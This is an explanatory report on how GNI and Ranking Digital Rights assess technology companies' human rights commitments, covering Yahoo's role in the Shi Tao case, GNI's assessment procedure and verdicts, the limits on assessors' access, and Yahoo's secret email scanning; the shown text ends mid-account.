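# Independent human rights assessments of technology companies and what they show about verifying voluntary commitments

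## How technology companies came to accept outside assessment

Since 2006 technology companies have promised to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship, and outsiders have tried to check whether they do. These are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises about conduct that no law requires a company to make. Two organisations have run the longest-lasting checks. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which companies, civil society groups, investors and academics founded in 2008, has outside firms confidentially examine its member companies from the inside. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a research group founded in 2013, scores companies on the policies they publish.

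The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company follows its framework, because most of the relevant events happen inside the company. Human rights groups had the same difficulty with Yahoo in 2005.

### Shi Tao, Google.cn and the question of choice

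On 20 April 2004 Shi Tao, an editor at a business newspaper in the Chinese city of Changsha, attended a staff meeting where a superior summarised a classified document containing instructions to the press for the weeks before the anniversary of the 1989 crackdown on pro-democracy protests. That night Shi sent his notes from a Yahoo China email account to the New York editor of a pro-democracy website. Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's Beijing office for the account's registration details, login times, IP addresses and two months of email (*Notice of Evidence Collection*, 2004). Yahoo China's employees complied the same day, according to *Shi Tao, Yahoo!, and the lessons for corporate social responsibility* (MacKinnon, 2007). In April 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for disclosing state secrets.

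The public learned of Yahoo's part from the verdict, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put on its website that September. The judges had cited account information from Yahoo's Hong Kong holding company that tied the email to Shi's newspaper office. A few days later Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, told a forum in Hangzhou that the company had to obey local law wherever it did business. "We don't know what they want that information for," he said, according to *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence in Shi Tao* (2005), from the CECC, a US government commission on China. In the first half of 2006 campaigners found three more Chinese dissidents whose account data Yahoo had given to the police.

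MacKinnon, who then taught journalism at the University of Hong Kong, found no convincing evidence that Yahoo's Beijing staff could have refused without serious consequences, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner concluded that they would have risked arrest. Yahoo's real choice came earlier, when it decided to keep its Chinese users' email on servers inside China. Microsoft kept Hotmail's servers outside China, and Google offered no email service hosted in the country.

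In January 2006 Google opened Google.cn, a Chinese search engine that left out results the authorities objected to. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *Google China*, the Chinese state had done the filtering until then, and Google had not censored its own results. Google told Congress that self-censorship conflicted with its most basic values, but that it expected the service to widen access to information. Microsoft had deleted the blog of the Beijing writer Zhao Jing for readers everywhere. After criticism, it promised to act only on written, legally binding orders and to block censored blogs only for readers inside China.

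These differences mattered a good deal to what came next. Three American companies had faced the same government, and each had set a different limit on what it would agree to, so a common standard could, at least in principle, change what a company did.

### Pressure from Congress and shareholders

On 15 February 2006, two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, which sold network equipment to China. Christopher Smith, the Republican who chaired the hearing, asked whether a company should have told the secret police where Anne Frank was hiding if local law required it. According to the transcript, *The Internet in China* (House Committee on International Relations, 2006), Smith said he would welcome a code of conduct from the companies themselves and pointed to the Sullivan principles, an earlier code for American firms in apartheid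 South Africa. In the same passage, he threatened to introduce a bill within days.

That bill was the Global Online Freedom Act. Its original form would have forbidden American companies to store user data on servers inside China. The version that Smith reintroduced in January 2007 would have let users sue over the disclosure of their data and fined companies up to $2 million. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and a dozen other groups endorsed it. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, did not. They worried, among other things, that it would be difficult to sort countries into those that restrict the internet and those that do not. MacKinnon, who also criticised the bill, quotes the law professors John Palfrey and Jonathan Zittrain, who suspected that the threat of a law might improve companies' behaviour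 more than the law itself would.

Congress never passed the bill, but shareholders also tried to set rules. In 2007, pension funds for New York City employees put a resolution to Yahoo's annual meeting that would have kept identifiable user data out of countries that treat political speech as a crime. Yahoo's board opposed "specific, static and highly prescriptive standards" and pointed to the talks it had joined on industry principles. Only 15.2 percent of shareholders voted in favour. Yahoo thus used the talks both to respond to the scandal and to argue against stricter rules written by others. This helps explain why companies that distrusted their critics stayed in the talks, though it does not prove bad faith.

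### The negotiations and the launch of GNI

Two separate groups began the talks. One consisted of Google, Microsoft, Vodafone and Yahoo, with the business association Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) facilitating and Harvard's Berkman Center advising. The Center for Democracy and Technology convened the other, which included technology leaders, investors and human rights advocates. The two groups merged, and on 18 January 2007 BSR's *Companies, Human Rights Groups, Investors, Academics and Technology Leaders to Address International...* (2007) made the effort public. It listed 24 participants, including five investment firms and, as an observer, the UN's special representative on business and human rights. The group planned to write principles and a framework to "hold signatories accountable", and to finish both within the year.

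Secrecy was an issue from the start of the talks on a code of conduct for internet companies. The Committee to Protect Journalists joined the talks in November 2006 and urged the other participants to make their work public, which they did two months later (*CPJ welcomes talks on code of conduct for Internet companies*, 2007).

The drafting ran well into 2008. Michael Samway, then a Yahoo lawyer and later a founding board member of GNI, remembered deep distrust between companies and campaigners, and among the companies themselves. *GNI: A Journey of Trust and Making Common Cause* (Samway, 2018) lists unexpected pauses, participants who walked out, and a takeover bid by one participant for another. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2013) gave a similar account from the campaigners' side, writing that trust between internet companies and human rights groups was "at an all-time low" in 2006.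 With so little trust, principles that nobody checked would have persuaded few of the critics.

GNI launched on 28 October 2008. Its organisers describe it as multistakeholder, meaning that companies govern it jointly with campaigners, investors and academics. The companies agreed to tell users more, assess human rights risks, ask governments for the legal basis of their demands, train staff, challenge violations and give whistleblowers a channel. They also accepted evaluation by outsiders. The Committee to Protect Journalists called Shi's case the catalyst in *CPJ joins launch of Global Network Initiative* (2008), and warned that the new body was no guarantee against another such case.

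Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the only companies to join GNI at the start, according to the Berkman Center's announcement. Vodafone and the Swedish operator TeliaSonera had taken part in the talks but did not join. Four years later, they were among eight telecommunications companies that agreed to a separate two-year collaboration with GNI.

When GNI launched, it had barely outlined how companies would be assessed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that day of "a skeleton for an independent watchdog body". GNI released its first assessment results three and a half years later, in April 2012. Google (2012) then called the agreement to bring in outside assessors an important part of GNI's credibility.

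The requirement for independent assessment also kept other companies away. The Global Network Initiative had seven member companies by December 2013, alongside 32 investors, academics and civil society members, according to MSI Integrity's report *Global Network Initiative*. In 2018, Samway complained that too many medium-sized and large technology companies still refused to join because members had to undergo an independent assessment.

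### The UN Guiding Principles and Ranking Digital Rights

While GNI's founders negotiated, the United Nations was working on what responsibilities companies in any industry have for human rights. UN members had failed to agree on a binding treaty for business, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the Harvard professor John Ruggie to find something that companies would accept in the meantime. Human rights organisations had wanted the treaty and at first opposed Ruggie's work, but in 2011 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously approved his Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

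The Guiding Principles have three parts. States have a duty to protect people against abuses by others, including businesses. Companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights. Victims should have better access to a remedy, in or out of court. Maréchal (2015) explains in *Ranking Digital Rights* that a technology company should therefore find out how its products affect people's rights, adopt policies that reduce the risks, consult the people most exposed, and offer them a way to complain. After 2011 a company could no longer easily answer, as Yahoo had in 2005, that it was only obeying local law. GNI has since built the Guiding Principles into its standards.

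MacKinnon, who had taken part in the GNI talks, founded RDR in 2013, and it published its first index in November 2015. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a larger organisation that also ranks companies, says RDR joined it in January 2024. RDR's method bears on Samway's complaint because researchers compile the ranking from companies' public documents, so a company cannot opt out of it as it can with GNI.

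Maréchal, who thanks MacKinnon for her mentorship and writes as a supporter, offers a theory of how the ranking should change companies. Low scores embarrass companies, and high scores bring them good publicity. Customers and investors can compare companies, campaigners learn which faults to press them on, and lawmakers see where national law holds their own companies back. A company's staff can also see from the published criteria what to fix. Maréchal concedes that the effects of such rankings are hard to measure and that changes are hard to attribute to the rankings.

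### Three distinctions

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) assesses a company's policies separately from how the company applies them. A process review examines whether policies, staff and procedures exist, and a case study follows how the company handled a particular event, usually a government demand. The 2012 results came from process reviews alone. GNI's *2012 Annual Report* (2012) schedules the case studies for 2013 and acknowledges that designing them was difficult and took longer than expected. Either policy or application can fail without the other, as Shi's case shows. Yang said in 2005 that Yahoo gave the police what satisfied "both our privacy policy and the local rules", and the terms of service that Shi had accepted allowed such disclosures. By that account, Yahoo's staff applied the policy correctly, and the fault lay in the policy and in the decision to host email in China.

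What a company publishes about its policies and actions can also differ from what it does. In February 2006 Michael Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, testified that when the demand about Shi arrived, "we had no information about the nature of the investigation". In July 2007 the Dui Hua Foundation's *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) drew attention to a copy of the security bureau's notice, in which the bureau had written that it was investigating the suspected "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities". Tom Lantos, who by then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Yahoo of giving Congress false information in the committee's *Committee Asks Yahoo Executives Testify About False Information Given Congress* (2007).

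Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, rejected the charge. In *Testimony of Michael J. Callahan* (Callahan, 2007), he says he learned of the wording only in October 2006, while reviewing Yahoo's answers to the Hong Kong privacy commissioner, and apologises for not going back to Congress with it. Even if that is entirely right, Yahoo's public account was wrong for months without his knowing, and the correction began with a regulator who could ask questions. A careful reader of the company's statements could not have detected the error. The Committee to Protect Journalists was still repeating it in October 2008, when it wrote that Yahoo had handed over the data "without knowing the reason".

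Outsiders can sometimes run a conduct test, which records what a company does instead of what it reports. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* (2006) examined Chinese search engines directly and found that Yahoo censored about as heavily as Baidu, the domestic market leader, and much more than Microsoft or Google. This was possible because anyone can run a search, but nobody outside Yahoo could have tested its answers to the police in the same way.

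Assessing a company's internal practices requires inside access, which usually comes with a duty of confidentiality. The accredited outside firms that assess members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can look at internal procedures and real cases. Readers cannot see this evidence, so they have to trust the assessor and the GNI board. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) works from public documents, so a company or critic who doubts a score can check the sources, but these contain only what the company chose to publish. Even inside access can leave gaps. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned from GNI in October 2013, after the leaks about US surveillance, it argued that no audit, however independent, would uncover what governments secretly required of companies.

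| | GNI | RDR |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An accredited assessor examines the company; the GNI board gives the verdict, called a determination | RDR's researchers |
| What evidence | Internal policies and procedures, and selected cases, seen in confidence | Policies and reports that the company has published |
| What is published | The board's determination and a summary; the assessor's full report stays confidential | Scores, the method and the evidence behind them |
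| How often | In rounds some years apart, with the first results in 2012 | Every one to two years from 2015 to 2022 |

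## How a Global Network Initiative assessment works and what it has concluded

A year after joining the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a company assesses itself by answering GNI's standard questions about its policies. It presents the answers to the GNI board, which treats them as information only. An outside assessor then examines the company every two to three years. GNI ran four cycles of these outside assessments between 2013 and 2022 and began a fifth in July 2024.

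The Global Network Initiative (GNI) sets out its assessment procedure in detail in two documents. *The GNI Principles at Work* reports on the fourth cycle, which covered 11 companies in 2021 and 2022. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) is the manual for the fifth cycle and lists every question an assessor has to answer. Because both documents come from GNI itself, they are better evidence of the rules than of how well people followed them.

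### Accreditation and the choice of assessor

GNI's Accountability Committee accredits the assessors. Any GNI member may join the committee after accepting its confidentiality and training rules. A firm applying for accreditation submits the CVs of the people who will lead the work, signs GNI's criteria on independence and competence, sends those people to a training session and signs a master agreement with GNI. Accreditation normally lasts two years. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, an assessor may charge only its usual fees and must disclose anything that might compromise its independence. For 12 months afterwards, it may not take a job with the company it assessed or advise that company on GNI matters.

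The company then chooses any assessor from the accredited pool, and the two sign a contract covering price, timetable and geographical scope. The contract can also add confidentiality duties beyond GNI's own. This arrangement gives assessors a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. If a GNI member doubts a chosen assessor's independence, the board decides the matter by a simple majority. In the fourth cycle, the 11 companies hired six of the 11 accredited assessors, including the law firms Foley Hoag, Osborne Clarke and Venable and the accountants Deloitte.

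### Case selection

Each assessment combines a process review with case studies of particular events. A large company can receive thousands of government requests in one assessment period, so GNI has the assessor look closely at about eight cases.

Campaigners, investors and academics in GNI begin the case selection by writing general guidance for the whole assessment cycle and then a list of suggested cases for each company. A working group of these non-company members discusses the list with the company and its assessor. The company also proposes cases. The assessor considers both sets and may add others, and the company and the assessor agree on the final list. If they leave out a case that the non-company members suggested, the assessor must name it in the report and explain why.

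GNI recommends that four of the eight cases deal with specific government demands, two about freedom of expression and two about privacy. At least two more should cover the company's due diligence, meaning its investigation of human rights risks before it launches a product, enters a country or signs a contract. The cases should include demands that the company refused or challenged as well as those it obeyed. Makers of network equipment such as Nokia and Ericsson do not usually receive government demands, so their cases are mostly about who wants to buy the equipment and what the buyer could do with it.

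Assessors examined 88 cases in the fourth cycle, 68 of which responded to suggestions from non-company members, according to the Global Network Initiative (GNI). That share makes it hard to argue that companies picked only their most favorable cases. But GNI warns that the cases are not a statistical sample and that "no inferences can be drawn" from them about the rest of a company's requests.

The fifth cycle added an optional exercise in which a company can present a current, difficult case to the Accountability Committee before its assessment and get advice in time to use it. If the company later includes the case as one of the eight in its assessment, the assessor checks that what the company told the committee was accurate and complete.

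### Drafting and company review

The assessor spends up to six months reading internal documents and interviewing staff. Assessors held 114 interviews in the fourth cycle, or about ten per company. The process review is a long questionnaire with suggested word limits. Its questions range from board oversight to how the company tells users it has removed their posts. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has procedures for challenging improper demands in court.

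Yahoo's conduct in China is a useful test of these questions. One is whether the company requests written demands that state their legal basis. That precaution would not have protected Shi Tao, because Yahoo's Beijing office had a written police notice naming the suspected offence. Another question, to be answered in a suggested 100 words, is what the company does to reduce the risks of collecting and storing personal information in the countries where it operates. Yahoo made the wrong decision about those risks, and an assessor using the present questionnaire would at least have had to write something about it.

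For each case study, the assessor fills in a template that records what happened, which company policies applied, what the company did and whether it followed those policies. The template ends with the assessor's comments.

The company may write the first draft of most of the assessment report. GNI reserves a few parts for the assessor, including the account of what information the assessor had, the evaluation of strengths and weaknesses, and the comments on each case. The assessor checks the company's draft by asking further questions and requesting evidence, and is responsible for the whole report. In a repeat assessment, the parties may copy answers word for word from the previous report if nothing important has changed, but the cases must be new.

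The company then reads the draft, corrects factual errors, suggests revisions and marks confidential material for removal. It also reviews the final draft. The report includes non-public information only with the company's express permission. A law firm also checks the text for antitrust problems, because some of its readers will be people who work for the company's competitors. Assessors must state whether the company gave them enough access. In the fourth cycle, all of them said it had, despite legal and commercial limits on what they could see.

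Since 2024 assessors have also been able to draw on legally required audits. *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* (Aung, 2024) gives the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to commission independent audits. An assessor may use such an audit to verify part of a platform's due diligence. Aung, who manages the assessments at GNI, writes that this saves work without weakening the check. Outsiders cannot easily judge that claim because GNI's public toolkit omits the guidance on which legal duties count as equivalent. GNI says it withholds the guidance to protect company staff in restrictive countries.

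### The review meeting and the vote

The assessor gathers evidence and makes recommendations but does not give a verdict. In the first four cycles, only the GNI board did that. In the fourth, the board had 22 members, 10 from companies and 12 from the other groups. Members received each report at least two weeks before the meeting, and the non-company members divided the reports among themselves for close reading. The assessor made a statement to the board, answered questions and left. The board then questioned the company's representatives, who left before it held a confidential vote.

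For the fifth cycle, GNI moved the first review to a task force drawn from the Accountability Committee. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) explains that the board had come to represent a shrinking share of the membership, which has grown from 22 when GNI began to more than 100. Task force members have three weeks to read each report through a secure portal, and cannot download or print it. They spend at least an hour on each company. The board then makes the final decision at a quarterly meeting. It must meet the task force before departing from a favourable verdict. If the task force's verdict is unfavourable, the company may attend and take part in the discussion.

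The task force can reach a verdict by consensus. If it doesn't, the Global Network Initiative's toolkit requires votes from two-thirds of the full task force and at least half of each constituency, and the company under assessment cannot vote. The toolkit's sample voting form has 12 members: six from companies, three from campaign groups, two academics and one investor. A verdict then needs eight votes, including at least half of each group. The six company members cannot pass a favourable verdict alone, and two of the three campaigners, or the single investor, can block one. The form has boxes for the two possible verdicts but not for a deadlock.

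GNI also stopped assessing all companies at once. The toolkit schedules newcomers for the second half of 2024 and returning companies, in two groups, for 2025. For returning companies, this leaves a gap of six months or a year between the end of the fourth cycle's review period, in October 2021, and the start of the fifth's. The gap includes the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and assessors may take cases from the gap only as an exception.

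### Publication and follow-up

In October 2023, after the fourth cycle, GNI published one report on all 11 companies. It gave the board's determination for each company, a summary of the company's policies and some of the recommendations. The cases dated from October 2019 to October 2021, so the public waited two to four years for any information about them from GNI. The assessors' own reports remain confidential unless the board agrees to release them.

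Under the new system, GNI puts the results in its annual reports. Companies can still keep any non-public information out. Each company also has to publish its own account of the experience within six months of GNI's report, in any format, such as a blog post or a chapter of its sustainability report.

GNI's toolkit advises companies that announce a result early to use the official phrase about good-faith effort and to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass". Yet GNI's own fourth-cycle report lists the board's determination of "compliance or non-compliance" for each company among the things GNI had to publish, so GNI seems unsure how much it wants the determination to mean.

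Companies in the fourth cycle had a year to report to the board on what they had done about the recommendations. The next assessor then records whether the company carried out each recommendation, is still working on it, or chose to deal with the problem in another way. A company may reject a recommendation, but it has to explain why.

### The good-faith standard

The board judges every company on whether it is making "a good faith effort to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over ...". GNI prefers this test to a grade because continuing changes in technology, law and government pressure would soon make a grade out of date.

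The standard concerns effort, so a company can meet it and still do harm. The board looks at how the company acted in specific cases to see how its procedures operate, but GNI states that the assessment does not judge the handling of any individual case. A company could therefore hand over a dissident's messages when it should have refused and still receive a favourable determination, if its procedures were reasonable and its staff were trying to follow them.

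GNI does not define good faith. The phrase ordinarily means an honest intention, which an assessor can only infer from documents and interviews. Nor does GNI say how much improvement is enough, or what baseline the board should measure it against. BT and Ericsson both received the full wording, "with improvement over time", at their first assessment, when there was no earlier one for comparison. Perhaps the board had their self-assessments in mind. The wording is also awkward for a company that already does everything GNI asks, since it would have little left to improve.

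Under the Global Network Initiative's toolkit, the board should consider a company's whole record over the assessment period, allowing for its size, business model and markets. The company's response to earlier recommendations is an important factor. But the toolkit sets no pass mark and lists no failings that would rule out a favourable verdict.

Leaving the standard loose is defensible. GNI's members include search engines, mobile operators, equipment makers and the foundation behind Wikipedia, and a fixed checklist would fit some of them badly. A strict rule might also penalize a company for staying in a difficult country where its departure would leave users worse off. But with a loose standard, two boards could read the same confidential report and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider could not tell which was right.

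### Corrective steps, special review and expulsion

GNI has three sanctions. The mildest, a corrective action plan, can apply even without an unfavourable verdict. If the assessor's final report identifies a compliance problem, the company must draw up a plan with a timetable and measures of success, and report its progress to GNI's executive director.

The board can go further and place a company under special review if the company falls short of GNI's requirements or fails to correct a known problem. The review lasts 120 days unless the board ends it early or extends it, and during that time the company must do whatever is necessary to comply. As a last resort, the board can terminate the company's membership, according to GNI's FAQ.

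Expelling a company would embarrass it but also end GNI's access to its internal records, so the board has a reason to keep a weak performer in and press it to improve. That may be better for users, but it also makes the threat of expulsion less believable.

### The determinations so far

None of the 30 assessments in the first four cycles is publicly known to have produced an unfavourable determination, or a special review or expulsion following one. The fourth-cycle report, for instance, records favourable determinations for BT and Ericsson at their first assessment, Nokia at its second, Meta at its third, and Google and Microsoft at their fourth. Corrective action plans are harder to rule out. A company might have completed one without the public knowing, because GNI needs a company's permission to publish non-public information about it.

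| Cycle | Companies assessed | Number | Unfavourable determinations publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | 3 | None |
| 2015/16 | Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Yahoo | 5 | None |
| 2018/19 | Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Verizon Media (Yahoo), Vodafone | 11 | None |
| 2021/22 | BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta (Facebook), Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone, Yahoo | 11 | None |

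The 30 assessments cover only 14 companies, counting Yahoo as one company despite its changes of ownership. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo account for 12 of the assessments.

Some companies are assessed in one cycle but not the next. The Global Network Initiative's *2018/2019 Company Assessments* lists Millicom and Telefónica, two telecom operators that do not appear in the fourth cycle. BT and Vodafone were assessed in the fourth cycle but are not among the 15 companies that GNI's FAQ lists for the fifth. The FAQ gives no reason. They have not necessarily resigned, because GNI does not assess companies that have only observer status. But no assessor will check in that cycle whether BT acted on the advice from its only assessment.

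The fifth cycle is running late. In January 2025 Aung reported that three companies had been assessed in the second half of 2024. Aung expected six more assessments in the first half of 2025 and the rest by the end of that year, with verdicts within six months. On that timetable, nine companies would have had verdicts by the end of 2025. Six finished in 2025: Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. According to Anjum (2026), in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*, GNI published information about them on 4 November 2026 and will publish the 2026 assessments separately in 2027. The 2026 group includes Cloudflare, Ericsson, Microsoft and Nokia. Anjum's announcement includes no verdicts, and the count of 30 runs only through the fourth cycle.

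### How much a favourable determination proves

If no company fails an assessment, the test may be too easy, or every company may deserve to pass. Suppose that 80 of every 100 companies comply with their commitments and all 80 pass, but the test is so lenient that 18 of the other 20 pass too. Then 80 of the 98 companies that pass deserve to, so learning that a company passed should raise confidence that it complies from 80 percent to about 82 percent.

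If a stricter test passed only 30 percent of the non-compliers, six of the 20 would get through, for a total of 86 passes, and confidence that a passing company complies would rise from 80 percent to 93. In general, if *p* is the share of companies that comply and *f* is the share of non-compliers that pass anyway, confidence after a pass is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). Confidence depends mostly on *f*. The usual way to estimate *f* would be to count how many companies known to have broken their commitments were caught by the board, but the board is not publicly known to have caught any.

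The run of 30 passes is some evidence that the assessments apply the lenient test. Under that test 98 percent of companies pass, so 30 passes in a row would happen about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent under the stricter test. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because they treat the assessments as 30 separate draws and many were return visits to the same few companies. If each of the 14 companies counts once, the chance that all of them would pass the stricter test is 12 percent.

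GNI's defenders can also dispute the 80 percent figure, because membership is voluntary and companies that expect to do badly have good reason not to join. Samway's complaint that technology companies refused to join because of the assessment fits this explanation. If 99 percent of members comply, even the stricter test would produce 30 straight passes about 81 percent of the time.

This is a fair reply, and the public record is not enough to refute it. But even if it is right, a pass adds little information. If 99 percent of members comply, a pass raises confidence in a member's compliance from 99 percent to 99.7, and most of the reassurance comes from the company's decision to join. There is also some reason to doubt that only virtuous companies joined. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped to found GNI after Congress had questioned them in public and threatened them with a law, which gave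 them a motive to join regardless of their conduct.

In the example, however, a single unfavourable determination would show that a company does not comply, because companies that comply never fail.

### What companies did with the recommendations

GNI emphasizes what companies learn more than the verdict. Its FAQ describes the assessment as a search for good practices and opportunities to improve. The recommendations contain information that the uniform verdicts lack.

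Google's assessments are the easiest to follow across several cycles. After the 2018/19 assessment, Google formalised its human rights programme and appointed a global head of human rights. In response to two recommendations, it started a symposium to keep staff informed about human rights work and developed training for its trust and safety and government affairs teams. In 2021/22 the assessor advised Google to enlarge the programme and to consider how its new Human Rights Executive Council could work with other leadership bodies. According to Anjum (2026), in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, Google had expanded the human rights team and made the council part of its Trust & Compliance Council by the 2025 assessment. These changes closely match the advice, though Anjum does not say that the advice caused them.

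In a smaller example, assessors had suggested that Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn learn more from each other, and by 2021/22 the two were regularly sharing what they knew about handling government requests. Meta had improved its training on GNI's principles and widened the range of situations in which it might investigate human rights risks. It had also told users more about how it collects, stores and retains their data, one of the few published examples that users could notice for themselves.

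Most of the other recommendations concern job titles, committees, training and documents. These internal changes matter, because a company with nobody in charge of human rights is unlikely to resist a government demand on human rights grounds. But GNI's summaries seldom connect a recommendation to a demand that the company later refused, or to a user whose data it protected.

Some recommendations also reveal gaps that a favourable verdict would hide. Zoom's fifth-cycle assessment led to a recommendation that it set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction. GNI asks every company in its questionnaire whether it has a senior-directed human rights function, and all 11 companies in the fourth cycle did. The advice to the Wikimedia Foundation, which relies heavily on its volunteer communities, was to write down standard procedures so that it answers demands from different governments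 consistently. MTN, an African mobile operator, needed to simplify its handbook on digital human rights for local staff who are not specialists.

In a recommendation that went further than most, the assessors suggested to Meta in 2021/22 that spot checks or internal audits of its responses to government demands could help it develop its policies. Such an audit could examine hundreds of randomly drawn cases, letting Meta estimate how often its staff depart from its own rules, which the GNI board cannot do from eight chosen cases.

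## What assessors could see and what they missed

A company under assessment can withhold some information from its assessor. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has accepted limits on disclosure since its founding, and these limits reduce what an assessor can examine and what reaches the board. Two member companies, Yahoo in 2015 and Google in 2018, did things that GNI's assessments were poorly suited to detect.

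### Four grounds for withholding information

In its report on the fourth cycle, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) gives four reasons why a company may withhold information. First, the law may forbid disclosure. In the United States, a company may have to keep secret a National Security Letter (an FBI demand for records that needs no judge's approval) or an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Second, user privacy can stop a company from discussing a user's case, even after newspapers have covered it. Third, a company may use attorney-client privilege to protect confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Fourth, it may protect trade secrets and other business information because its competitors sit on the GNI board.

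Lawyers often handle government demands, so a company's discussion of whether to obey or fight one is likely to be privileged as legal advice. An assessor may then see the demand and the company's response but not the reasoning behind the response, and judging good faith depends most on that reasoning.

Under the Global Network Initiative's current toolkit, the company has to tell the assessor what it is withholding, as specifically as it can. The assessor must report whenever the missing information materially affected the work. These rules can work for a privileged memo, because the company can admit that the memo exists, but they fail for a secret surveillance order that the company is not allowed to mention.

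The people who vote on the verdict see less than the assessor did. Members of the review task force may not ask the assessor for non-public information beyond the written report, and the assessor may not volunteer any. A company can decline to name the country in a case study if it finds another way to make discussion possible. GNI also discourages everyone involved from choosing cases that the company cannot describe in enough detail. This makes the meeting more productive, but it steers selection away from the events companies have the most reason to keep quiet about.

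### How assessors worked around the limits

When assessors in the fourth cycle could not see a document, they sought the information by interviewing senior managers and other staff, sending written questions, reading secure documents on employees' screens, and examining records of government requests and the company's replies.

The records are the best of these substitutes because they date from the event. An assessor who had only interviewed Yahoo's general counsel about Shi Tao would have repeated his mistaken account of what the company knew.

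Every assessor in the fourth cycle reported sufficient access, but the Global Network Initiative (GNI) had been less confident about its first full assessments. Its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged "limitations on assessor access to company information" and named attorney-client privilege as one cause. *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, a statement from the digital rights group Access Now, said the assessors had struggled to get all the information they needed. It listed the same four grounds for withholding information and asked for "full and unfettered access" as far as the law allowed. In the 2011 and 2012 process reviews, the full board had seen only redacted versions of the assessors' reports, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out at the time.

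Companies could withhold information on the same grounds in the fourth cycle as in 2014, but GNI described assessors' access much more favourably. Experience may explain some of the change. By the fourth cycle, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had been through several assessments, and Foley Hoag, one of the original assessors, was still conducting them.

But "sufficient" here means sufficient to conduct the assessment as GNI defines it, and that definition allows companies to withhold material. An assessor who knew nothing about a company's FISA orders could honestly have signed the statement. Readers would learn more from a count of how often each company withheld something, and on which ground, than from the word "sufficient".

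### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's resignation

GNI had already lost one of its founding members, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), because of secret orders. The EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents earlier that year about the agency's surveillance, including its use of data from internet companies.

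EFF argued in its letter that the most important part of GNI's work was an honest audit of its members, and that everyone in GNI should be able to stand by what it published. The leaks had made clear that companies could not talk about secret American orders, even in GNI's confidential discussions. EFF therefore would no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies had told it about their products' security or their internal processes. Because of the same secrecy, EFF doubted that any audit could uncover what governments had made companies do.

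In its letter, EFF credited GNI with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and supported the groups that wanted to stay. It said it was no longer taking part because the US surveillance programmes had not been seriously reformed.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) came closest to a public answer three months later, when it released the first full assessment results. In *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014), GNI conceded that "it was not possible to assess" how companies responded to US national security requests, because American law prevented them from disclosing anything about those requests. It concluded that the law needed to change and promised to campaign harder for transparency. GNI had accepted EFF's main factual point, but the two still disagreed about whether a human rights group should endorse an assessment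 with such a large gap.

Human Rights Watch (2014) confirmed that neither the assessors nor the GNI board had been able to examine national security requests. The admission carries some weight because the group had a seat on the board and had helped to reach the verdicts. The group proposed indirect tests that a company could take without breaking the law. An assessor could ask whether the company challenges excessive secrecy and overbroad surveillance, protects its services by technical means, and lobbies for better surveillance laws. Some companies were already fighting gag orders in court, and four GNI members had joined a campaign for surveillance reform.

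These tests are useful, but they measure a company's general attitude to surveillance, and a company with a good attitude can still give in to a particular order. Evidence about specific cases was also still lacking by the time of the next results. In July 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that there was still "almost no information" with which to judge how companies responded to specific national security requests.

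### Yahoo's secret email scanning

On 7 July 2016 GNI announced a favourable determination for Yahoo, and on 4 October Reuters reported that the company had secretly searched all its customers' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence. *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016) relied on two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. They said Yahoo's legal team had received a classified directive in 2015 to look for a set of characters. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel, Ron Bell, had email engineers write software that copied matching messages and stored them for the government to retrieve.

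Nobody told Yahoo's security team about the software. The team found it in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned. According to Reuters' sources, he told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

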